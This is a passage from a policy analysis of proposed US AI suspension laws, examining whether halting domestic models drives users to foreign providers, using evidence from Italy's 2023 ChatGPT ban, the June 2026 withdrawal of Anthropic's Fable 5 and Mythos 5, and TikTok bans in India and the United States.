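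Naming a model is quick and leaves no doubt about what must stop, but developers can rename or alter models. By default, an order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of a suspended model. It would cover models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's answers too, but only those developed after the developer receives the order. Even if Moonshot did copy Fable through distillation, as the White House alleged, an order against Fable issued after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would not have covered K3.

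### Hard cases

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from covered systems in the previous year. Meta trains large models but makes most of its money from advertising, so its status could depend on whether that total includes advertising its models help to sell. The bill gives no rule for dividing such revenue. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue condition.

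Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has no commercial product. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a system to others, so it would exempt this laboratory however powerful its models were. The FRONTIER Act could halt the laboratory's training or internal use if it had crossed the compute threshold. Because the laboratory has no customers, a halt would not shift any use to foreign providers.

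The AI Kill Switch Act also covers companies that operate a system containing a covered model, but only if they pass the same revenue test. A software company that the act doesn't cover would still lose a model it uses over the internet once the developer obeyed an order. It could then connect its product to a foreign open-weight model, and its customers might not notice. One company's switch could move thousands of people to a foreign model who would never have opened an account with a foreign provider themselves.

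An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind only the developer and those connected with it, so someone who downloaded the weights earlier and fine-tuned them independently could argue that the order does not apply to them. The bill's compute test counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a startup that cheaply adapts a very large foreign model might itself count as a frontier developer.

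**An open-weight model on other companies' servers.** Ted Lieu has said that his bill would not affect open-weight models as written. But its definition seems to include a cloud company that earns $500 million from hosting one, so the bill might reach the largest hosts even though it can't reach private copies. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese laboratory with American customers. An American host that worked with that laboratory would also have to obey an order, but one that had only downloaded the weights could dispute it. A Senate bill, S. 2938, is broader for future releases because it counts publishing an open-source system as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

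A hospital or power company that depends on a suspended model would lose the service, even though neither bill would treat it as a developer or provider. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown, but it does not guarantee such users continued access.

### Narrow and wide classes

Suppose the best domestic models supply 100 units of use and weaker domestic models supply another 200. If an order covers only the best models, 42 units move abroad, as in the first example with an uncovered domestic model. If it covers all domestic models, users have no domestic substitute, and 210 units move abroad at the same 70% leakage rate.

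The wider order makes sense if the weaker models are also dangerous and foreign providers can't easily replace them. If equally capable foreign models remain available, criminals can use those, and the wider order mainly drives away ordinary customers. Without border measures, a government therefore has little reason to suspend models weaker than the best foreign ones.

A narrow order can leave other models with the same dangerous capability available at home. Anthropic said in June that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that the government had seen Fable find. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Anthropic also argued that recalling every model with one narrow way around its safeguards would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier, because no developer can make safeguards perfect. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both arguments, but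 they show how one finding can justify an order that is either too narrow or far too wide.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is one of the broader proposals. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the bill would ban systems that "surpass human intelligence" or can subvert shutdown commands, and would pause "advanced AI development," but it gives no measurable threshold for either. A government that sets a numerical threshold may have to defend it in court, as the Interior Department did in 2010, when a judge faulted its 500-foot line for deepwater drilling.

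Combining tests avoids some of these errors. The California report would use compute, if at all, as a cheap first filter to find models that deserve closer examination. The EU's AI Act takes a somewhat similar approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also consider test results and the number of users, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. For a suspension, a government could routinely test every model above a low compute threshold and suspend only those that showed the dangerous skill, but it would need to do the testing before the emergency.

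### Exemptions and staged restrictions

A government can also cover a wide class of systems but exempt some users. On 26 June, two weeks after its first letter, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic said these partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A hospital in Toronto would not have qualified, so an exemption like this does little to keep foreign customers. Defenders who need a model during an attack can't wait two weeks, so a government would have to draw up the list of exempt users in advance.

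The AI Kill Switch Act describes milder measures for the Secretary to consider: slowing a service down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. If the earlier version lacks the dangerous capability, moving customers to it keeps them with a domestic provider. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order that applied only while a model lacked a particular safeguard. A government could include the same condition in its orders to every company.

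These measures reduce leakage only if a provider can separate dangerous use from ordinary use. Suppose 10 of every 100 units of use involve hacking and the leakage rate is 70%. A filter that blocks only those 10 units would send 7 abroad, but one that also blocks 20 units of ordinary programming would send 21. The separation can be hard to make. By Anthropic's account, the technique behind the June order essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which is also what many programmers pay for.

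## What users did when AI services were withdrawn in Italy and the United States

When a government orders an AI service suspended, its users may wait, get around the block, or switch to another domestic service or a foreign one. Researchers have been able to observe these responses after two such orders, which cut off ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for about 19 days in June 2026. Most of the research uses GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because anyone can see what its users did on public projects and when.

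### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. OpenAI complied by blocking anyone who appeared to be in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after addressing the authority's privacy concerns.

Because ChatGPT was already a foreign service in Italy, the episode can show how people get around a withdrawal and how much work they lose, but not a shift from domestic to foreign providers.

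The first estimate of its effects appeared within three weeks of the order. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

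The subtraction removes anything that affected all three countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. The result is correct only if Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as Austrian and French programmers.

The study reported that Italian developers' output, measured by releases (packaged versions of a program that other people can download), fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. On an average day, about 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the order lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian sample contained about 960 such users, so about 12 fewer people published a release each day. These users' total activity did not change significantly. Among users who listed no organisation, the study found no significant change on any measure.

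In 2024 the same authors replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison countries. They recorded whether each user did any of several kinds of productive work on a given day, instead of relying on releases. They found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output for Italian users as a whole, except that people closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes). Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became slightly more active, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

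The headline finding changed mainly because the revision measures something different. Releases are so rare that a dozen people's activity can halve the rate, and the broader measures in the first paper had already shown no significant change. The revision also covers four working days instead of two, and divides users by account age instead of by whether they list an organisation.

The result for newer users is less certain than it appears. The paper tests many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and after correction for this, only the rise in accepted changes remained clear. The paper suggests that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code and that they couldn't recognise the faults. This explanation is more plausible for a chatbot in early 2023 than for the models a government might suspend now.

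Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the order, four weeks during it and four weeks after ChatGPT returned. They counted the projects people started, the code changes they saved and the changes they proposed to other projects. In Italy, the total fell by 6.4% during the withdrawal and returned to normal afterwards. Activity among the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

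| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time after the order | Two working days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks, plus four after the return |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release | Whether a user did any productive work that day | How much work a user did that week |
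| Overall effect | About −50%, then none | None significant | −6.4% |
| Newer users | None significant | Slightly more active | −15.2% |

The later studies measure different things, which could explain why their findings on newer users seem to contradict each other. If the same number of people worked on a given day but each did less, a yes-or-no measure of whether they worked would show no change, while a count of their work would fall. One study also defines newer users as roughly the newest half of accounts, and the other as the newest quarter. The 6.4% fall is the better guide to a suspension lasting weeks because it covers the whole withdrawal. The margin of error puts that fall between about 2% and 10%.

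### Getting round the block

Some Italians looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. In both versions of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used search data from 25 EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched without the order for VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another country so that the user seems to be there. Actual searches exceeded the estimate by 52 percentage points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so these figures show a burst of interest but not how many people installed a VPN.

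The paper also reports on the use of Tor, a free network that hides where a user is by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. The number of Italians who connected through bridges, unlisted computers that are harder for websites to recognise, rose by 9% to 10% that week. The number who connected in the ordinary way hardly changed. These figures count users rather than searches, but people use Tor for many purposes, and nobody knows how many of the extra users opened ChatGPT.

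VPN companies often announce large jumps in demand after a block. They profit from the publicity, and a percentage rise means little without the starting number of users. It also doesn't show how many new customers wanted the blocked service.

People at work were probably less able to get round the block than people at home. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. A business would also find it awkward to build a product on a connection that hides where its staff are.

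Bonabi and colleagues doubt that VPNs affected their results much. They repeated their analysis using only the first week of the withdrawal, when they assume few people had a VPN, and got similar estimates. But the search data suggest that interest in VPNs peaked that same week, which weakens the test. If many Italians did keep using ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it is larger than 6.4%.

Sources disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. The revised paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky says that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023 and Claude did not reach Europe until May 2024. The launch dates are more convincing, so Italians probably could not have switched to either.

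GitHub Copilot, an OpenAI-powered tool that completed code as a programmer typed, stayed available. If many people had switched to it, output should have fallen less in projects using the programming languages it fully supports. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in other projects. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that few people switched, because the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. A modest shift is still possible, since output did fall less in projects using the supported languages.

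### Financial analysts and share prices

Evidence from outside programming suggests that some professionals used less AI rather than turning to a VPN or another tool. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues applied software that detects AI-written text to the work of financial analysts. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the withdrawal, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same company. The software misjudges some documents, but comparing the groups is still informative if it makes similar mistakes about both.

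An earlier version of the research, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, also found a wider gap between the prices at which people offered to buy and sell Italian shares. The gap widened most for companies with few professional investors and little analyst coverage. This fits the authors' view that small investors had been using ChatGPT to understand company news.

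*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), a summary of the project from the lead author's university, reports that Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI returned 8.7% less than similar European stocks during the month. Newer and smaller companies did about 7% worse than larger, established ones.

The lost work alone can hardly explain the 8.7% fall. A company that lost 6.4% of its output for four weeks and never made it up would lose about 0.5% of a year's output. Investors may also have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, and a month of returns in one country also reflects unrelated news. The 8.7% is better evidence of how investors reacted to the order than of how much work Italian companies lost.

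### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two models withdrawn in the United States had been on the market for three days, but adoption had been fast. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers traffic through a service that connects companies' live products to many laboratories' models. It reports that within four days of its release, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's best public model.

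| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyber-defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic disables both models for every customer |
| 13–17 June | Z.ai announces GLM-5.2 and then publishes its weights |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic releases another model, Sonnet 5 |
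| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It applied only to foreigners, but American customers also had to find a substitute because the company could not tell the two groups apart.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it from many other models, at home or abroad.

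Fable 5 was less attractive when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that flagged harmless programming requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they were to pay extra for it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints about the limits and about worse performance, and reports that Anthropic extended subscribers' access to 12 July. Some customers who stayed away may therefore have been reacting to the changed product rather than the interruption.

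Users also had reason to expect another interruption. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations between Anthropic and the administration as a "fragile truce".

### What Fable's users used instead

The most detailed evidence comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), by Yining Hua of Harvard University. Hua studied pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model behind a change. Hua used this line to find 297 developers who had worked with Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

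Most of the work Hua could see continued on Anthropic models. In the three days before the order, 82.3% of the first group's Claude-marked pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

| Period in 2026 | Claude-marked pull requests that name Fable 5 | Pull requests with a Claude mark, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May–9 June, before the release | – | 6.7% |
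| 9–12 June, Fable 5 available | 82.3% | 16.5% |
| 15–30 June, suspension | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| 2–15 July, after the return | 26.9% | 8.1% |

The right-hand column shows that little of the work is marked as Claude's. Of the 253 developers who opened a pull request during the suspension, only 84 opened one with that mark. Multiplying the shares shows that Hua's data link Opus 4.8 to about 5% of everything the group submitted in those weeks. The data identify only Claude models, so the middle column doesn't count developers who switched to OpenAI or Z.ai. We therefore can't use the 74.6% to work out how many of Fable's users left Anthropic.

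Few developers seem to have moved to rival companies, though the evidence is weak. The marked share fell back to 6.7%, exactly where it had been before Fable 5 came out. A large move to rivals should have pushed it lower, unless the developers who stayed became more likely to leave the mark in place. The simplest reading is that people used the new model heavily for three days and then went back to their old habits.

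Hua's main question was whether losing the better model reduced the amount of finished work. To answer it, she measured how often project owners merged a pull request, meaning that they accepted the change, within seven days. She averaged the two periods with Fable 5 and subtracted the suspension:

effect of access = (merge rate before + merge rate after) ÷ 2 − merge rate during the suspension

The calculation also adjusts for lasting differences between developers and for day-to-day changes that the comparison group shared. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is consistent with no effect. Developers used Fable 5 for only some of their work when it was available. Its share of their marked work was about 54 percentage points higher in those periods than during the suspension, so dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives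 an estimated effect of about 2.7 points for a pull request that used it. That estimate is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The developers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Opus 4.8 had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on one leading test of programming ability, but losing the better model made little measurable difference to everyday work. Users have little reason to look for a foreign supplier if they can keep working as before.

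The merge rate is a crude measure, however. It was about 93% before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, so a merge mostly shows that a programmer considered the job finished. Hua did find a significant gain of 3.6 points from having Fable 5 in one alternative calculation, which covered all pull requests and gave each developer equal weight. The study also did not cover the defenders who lost Mythos 5, whose work depended much more on abilities that only the newest model had.

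Fable 5's 26.9% share after its return is a poor measure of how many users the suspension drove away permanently. A third of the marked pull requests in July named no model, mostly because of one developer's custom footer. Without them, Fable's share would be about 41%. The half-allowance rule, the release of Sonnet 5 and the American holiday on 4 July probably lowered the share further. Most of the missing use was never at risk of moving to foreign providers, because developers could choose another Claude model.

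### GLM-5.2 and the June traffic figures

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, groups OpenRouter's daily data by company and concludes that GLM took the share Anthropic lost. The table combines some of the post's figures.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
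| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell, but the 20.7% includes usage driven by excitement about the launch of Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, the fall is 1.5 points rather than 3.1. GLM's rise is also smaller than it looks, because it started from nearly 2% of the traffic rather than zero. The post's own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June.

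The four other Chinese companies lost far more than Anthropic did. Their combined share fell by 8.5 points between the week of Fable's release and the end of the month, and MiniMax alone lost 4.3. Much of GLM's growth could therefore have come from developers who already used Chinese models and switched to a better one. The combined share of all five Chinese companies fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%, when leakage should have raised it.

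That last comparison needs some care because the post seems to treat other companies inconsistently. Its eight companies account for nearly 100% of traffic in early June but only 95% at the end. Among the eight alone, the Chinese share rose from about 68% to 69%. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, put Anthropic at about 12.3% of OpenRouter's tokens just before the release, far below the 19.1% in the table. Weekly changes are probably more reliable than the levels, but a shift of one or two points could result from how the traffic was counted.

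If Anthropic had kept its peak share of the growing market, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June. It handled 5.6 trillion, about 1 trillion fewer. GLM's weekly traffic grew by about 1.8 trillion tokens over the same fortnight. Even if the whole shortfall had gone to GLM, it would account for little more than half of that growth.

### Separating the order from the launch

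The order and the launch of GLM-5.2 came so close together that TLDR AI's 15 June newsletter, *Anthropic Fable shutdown, GLM-5.2, OpenRouter Fusion* (2026), has both in its headline. Daily traffic helps a little to separate their effects. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM-5.2 was not yet available through OpenRouter. If the order alone had pushed people towards GLM, they could have used GLM-5.1 that day, but GLM's traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its average before the order. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 began to appear in the data, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when Z.ai published the weights.

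The growth therefore followed the launch of the new model rather than the loss of the old one. The order could still have added to the growth by giving developers a reason to try an alternative that week. Nobody can measure this effect from these data because there is no comparable group of developers who saw the launch but kept access to Fable 5.

A strong Chinese model can attract many users even when every American model remains available. The blog post cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model. GLM-5.2 had similar appeal. It cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8 on Vercel's service, and *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it came second only to Opus 4.8 on three long programming tests. Former Fable users who cared about price therefore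 had a reason to switch even without the order, and those who cared most about quality could still get a better American model.

In Vercel's figures, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June. OpenAI's share rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, and the four leading American laboratories together took 95%. Some customers may have moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, but almost no money moved abroad. Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April, so the June fall may be ordinary variation. Its share returned to 65.1% in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

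Open-weight models' share of Vercel's traffic, measured in tokens, rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. Much of the increase came from DeepSeek, which was already growing before the order. GLM-5.2's daily volume on the service rose about fiftyfold in two weeks, though the model was new and started from almost nothing.

Customers of both services can change a setting and send their work elsewhere the same day. If even these customers moved little of their spending abroad, people with a single subscription probably moved less during those 19 days.

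### How an industry-wide order would differ

Italy stopped one chatbot, and the United States stopped two Anthropic models while Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Vercel's figures may show customers moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, a switch that an industry-wide order would prevent.

The June suspension is still a fair guide to one kind of industry-wide order. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the government had ordered every American company to suspend models at that level, the order might have stopped the same two models and no others already on sale. OpenAI was also holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request for part of the month, so customers could not switch to a newer American rival. The evidence suggests that a suspension this narrow and short would shift little use to foreign providers when strong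 domestic models are available just below the threshold.

An order that also covered Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would remove the models that most of Fable's visible users fell back on, and GLM-5.2 would become one of the best programming models still available. Three quarters of the marked work in Hua's sample moved to a domestic model outside the order, compared with 40 of 100 units in the invented example at the start. Hua's figure is evidence only of how people behave when such a model exists.

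Businesses had used Fable 5 for only three days when it was withdrawn, and had hardly begun to build products on it. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's view that this limited the direct losses. Most customers could return to the model they had been using the week before. A company that had spent a year building on a model would have no recently used model to return to, and if the suspension lasted several months, it would have to choose a new supplier instead of waiting.

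The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies or traffic reports separates customers abroad from those in the United States. The American order cut off customers abroad too, and they had more reason than Americans to distrust an American supplier afterwards. OpenRouter and Vercel could probably come closest to measuring leakage, because each handles requests from individual accounts. They could identify the accounts that used Fable 5 on 11 June and count, by country, where those accounts sent their work the following week. Vercel's report gives only totals, which don't distinguish a German company that moved to GLM from a new customer who had never used Claude.

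## Where users went after TikTok was banned in India and shut down in the United States

Most customers who lost Fable 5 could fall back on another American model, so the June 2026 order shows little about which country's products people choose when the best domestic ones disappear. Two bans on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, are more informative. India banned it permanently in 2020, and it went offline in the United States for about 14 hours in January 2025.

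India and the United States both acted against a foreign product, whereas an industry-wide AI suspension would remove domestic ones. Neither ban reduced domestic supply, so neither has a leakage rate in the strict sense. But researchers and analytics companies did record whether people who lost TikTok turned to apps from their own country, a friendly country or a rival.

### India's ban

On 29 June 2020, after a violent clash on the border with China, the Indian government banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. Caixin's *What Will Chinese Apps Do After India Ban?* (2020) reports that TikTok had 200 million users in India and that Apple and Google removed all 59 apps from their stores within days.

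Removing an app from a store does not disable the copies already on people's phones. In India, the app companies disabled those copies themselves, as Gosain explains in *App Servers not ISPs are Blocking App Usage in India*. TikTok, among the strictest, read the country code on the phone's SIM card and blocked Indian subscribers. Gosain cites anecdotal evidence that the companies cooperated because they hoped the ban would be temporary. The government made it permanent in January 2021.

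Users first rushed to Indian apps. *Indian video-sharing apps surge in popularity on TikTok ban* (Reuters, 2020) reports one company's claim that its app added 22 million users in 48 hours. The figure was probably exaggerated, or included people who already had the app. Sensor Tower estimated that three leading alternatives (Roposo from India, Zili from China and Dubsmash from the United States) had 21.8 million downloads combined over about three weeks.

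Chinese apps that were not on the government's list also grew. Snack Video topped the Google Play chart in India from 21 July and gained more than 23 million downloads after the ban, Entrackr reported. According to Business Standard's *Clones of banned Chinese apps return to mobile phones in India*, many users did not know that such apps were Chinese. The government blocked Snack Video and 42 other apps in November, and a clone with almost the same name then gained over 10 million downloads. Within about two years India had banned more than 500 Chinese apps, according to EMARKETER. An order that names individual AI models could also require repeated additions.

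In the longer run, American companies gained the most. Instagram began testing Reels, its imitation of TikTok, in India in July 2020, and YouTube introduced its own, Shorts, the same year. The Star's *India's influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024) reports that Indians posted about six million Reels a day in the first year after the ban, compared with 2.5 million videos a day on Moj, a leading Indian app.

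Moj still had more than 150 million monthly users in January 2023, according to MediaNews4U. Its owner, ShareChat, had bought the rival Indian app TakaTak for about $221 million. ShareChat later wrote off 816 crore rupees, about 44% of the price, according to Inc42's *How ShareChat's Short Video App Moj Lost Its Mojo*.

### Measuring the shift in India

Economists working for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated the effect of India's TikTok ban for an antitrust case. They compared India with a "synthetic" India, a weighted average of other countries that had matched India's use of the apps before the ban. Nine months after the ban, time spent on Facebook had risen by over 60% in India and had not changed in synthetic India. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and by about 25% in synthetic India, so Indians were spending roughly twice as long on it as they would have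 without the ban.

Meta had an interest in finding a large effect because it wanted to show that it competed with TikTok. Some of the increase may also reflect the arrival of Reels rather than the loss of TikTok. But Meta had built Reels to compete with TikTok, and a foreign AI company could likewise improve its product to win customers during a long suspension.

*Blocking the Giants* (Sun, 2024) provides independent evidence from 29 of the banned apps and 12,264 competitors on iPhones. Sun used a language model to score how closely each competitor's description resembled those of the banned apps, then measured how that competitor's share of monthly users changed after June 2020. The average competitor gained almost no share, while the 5% most similar to the banned apps gained about 19 times as much. Moj and Josh, two Indian copies of TikTok, expanded rapidly. Sun found no such pattern in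 the United States or the rest of the world, which makes the pandemic an unlikely explanation.

Most Indians use Android phones, so Sun's sample is not typical of the country. Her result still suggests users look for the closest replacement for the particular thing they lost. If the same holds after an AI suspension, programmers would move to foreign models that are good at programming, and the average quality of all foreign models would not reliably predict how many programmers left.

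### The American shutdown

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance nine months to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban from 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, shut itself down the following evening and began to return about 14 hours later, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January, his first day in office, he delayed enforcement by 75 days. TikTok stayed out of Apple's and Google's app stores until mid-February.

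During those hours, people seem to have shifted most of their TikTok time to other American apps. Depending on the measurement, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook than during the same hours on earlier weekends. YouTube tracked people who tried to open TikTok, failed and opened something else within five minutes. They spent the most time on Facebook, followed by Instagram and YouTube.

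Advertisers also moved to Meta's apps. In *The cost of banning TikTok*, Donati and Fong (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare advertising on those apps in the United States with other countries. The outage raised spending by 22.4% and the price of reaching a thousand viewers by 12.1%. In a summary of an earlier version, they report that large advertisers kept up their higher spending on Meta after TikTok returned, while small ones cut back or left. Even a half-day interruption can therefore shift some business for longer, especially among customers with the staff and money to use several suppliers, though these advertisers also had reason to fear that the ban would return.

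### The rush to RedNote

The best-known response to the American ban was a move to another Chinese app, Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, which began several days before the shutdown. RedNote had about 300,000 daily users in the United States in early January and 3.4 million on 13 January, according to an estimate in Zawya's *Chinese app RedNote gained millions of US users this week*. DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu's brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025) notes that newcomers arrived even though the app had no serviceable English interface. This language barrier might have protected American companies, but RedNote added automatic translation on 18 January, within days of the surge, according to *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026).

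The size of the migration is uncertain. DianDian Data counted 13.08 million RedNote downloads outside China in January, about a fifth of them in the United States. That is roughly 2.6 million American downloads for the whole month, but the other estimate implies that RedNote had gained more daily users than that by 13 January. By either estimate, only a small fraction of TikTok's American users moved, and many of them presumably kept using TikTok while it worked.

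Few newcomers seem to have stayed as active as they were at first. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (Feng, Dong and Lei, 2025) tracked 1,299 US-based newcomers, whose posts peaked at 2,106 on 19 January and fell to 64 on 4 April, a drop of 97%. The study found its subjects through tags such as "TikTok Refugee", so it mainly covers people who had joined in a public event. It also counts posts, so it could miss people who stopped posting but kept watching.

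Estimates of use show a smaller decline. TechNode's *Xiaohongshu's US user base plummets amid TikTok ban suspension* (2025) cites two analytics companies, one of which found that use fell by more than half within days, while the other found that it fell by 17%. When TikTok returned to the app stores, RedNote's downloads dropped by 91% in five days, but it still had about a quarter more daily users than before TikTok's removal, according to The Star's *Rednote fades as TikTok doubles downloads on return to iPhones* (2025). In October 2025 it had more than 2.8 million daily users outside China, but that figure covers many countries, so it can't be used to tell how many of the Americans remained.

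Some TikTok users joined RedNote, another Chinese app, partly to protest a law aimed at Chinese apps, and not only to watch short videos. *Discipline and Resistance* (2025) describes RedNote as both a place of resistance and a "short-term shelter", where Chinese censorship made it difficult to stay for long. People who want a working programming tool would have less reason to choose a foreign AI model as a protest, but also less reason to leave it once they had made their point.

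The dispute over TikTok ended with a deal in late 2025 that gave American investors majority control of its US business. The number of daily US users fell from about 92 million to between 86 and 88 million after they took over, then recovered to 90 million, according to *TikTok US usage rebounds to 90 million after ownership transition* (Gülen, 2026).

### What decided where people went

| | India | United States |
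|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | Nine months |
| Length | Permanent | About 14 hours, and almost four weeks out of the app stores |
| Main domestic substitutes | New apps such as Moj and Josh | Instagram, Facebook and YouTube |
| Main foreign substitutes | Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | RedNote |
| Companies that gained most | American | American |

The quality and familiarity of the substitutes mattered more than their nationality. Many Indians tried domestic apps, but Instagram and YouTube already had the audiences that video-makers wanted. In the United States, more than nine in ten young TikTok users in one study already used Instagram, and a similar share used YouTube, so they could switch to apps they already had. Similarly, in *Regulating Social Media*, a survey of 108 people about Nepal's TikTok ban, respondents most often named Instagram and Facebook as alternatives.

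Americans had nine months' warning of the shutdown, but most waited until TikTok stopped working before moving to other apps. Lee's *RedNote sings in light of TikTok's looming ban* reports that Instagram's daily users rose by only 1% in the week before the shutdown, while RedNote's use multiplied. The length of the ban mattered more than the warning, because India's long ban gave companies time to copy TikTok and gave video-makers no reason to wait for its return.

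During an AI suspension, the customers who already used a foreign model alongside a domestic one would likewise find it easiest to switch.

### Social networks and AI models

TikTok is worth more to each user when friends and video-makers use it too, which economists call a network effect. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues measured how this changes people's choice of substitutes in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025). In early January 2025 they asked 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 how much they would have to be paid to go without Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks. Each participant answered for one of the three apps in three situations: TikTok stays available, the participant alone gives it up, or everyone in the country loses it.

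The researchers selected one participant in ten and drew a random payment for each. If the payment exceeded the price the person had named, the researchers offered it in return for giving up the app. The named price affected only whether someone got the offer, not the amount, so participants did best by naming their true price.

The table shows the percentage of participants who valued the app more in the first situation named, minus the percentage who valued it less.

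| Situations compared | Instagram | YouTube | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone loses TikTok, against nobody losing it | 13.9 | 24.4 | −0.7 |
| Everyone loses TikTok, against nobody losing it | 48.1 | 41.8 | 14.8 |
| Everyone loses TikTok, against participant alone losing it | 25.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 |

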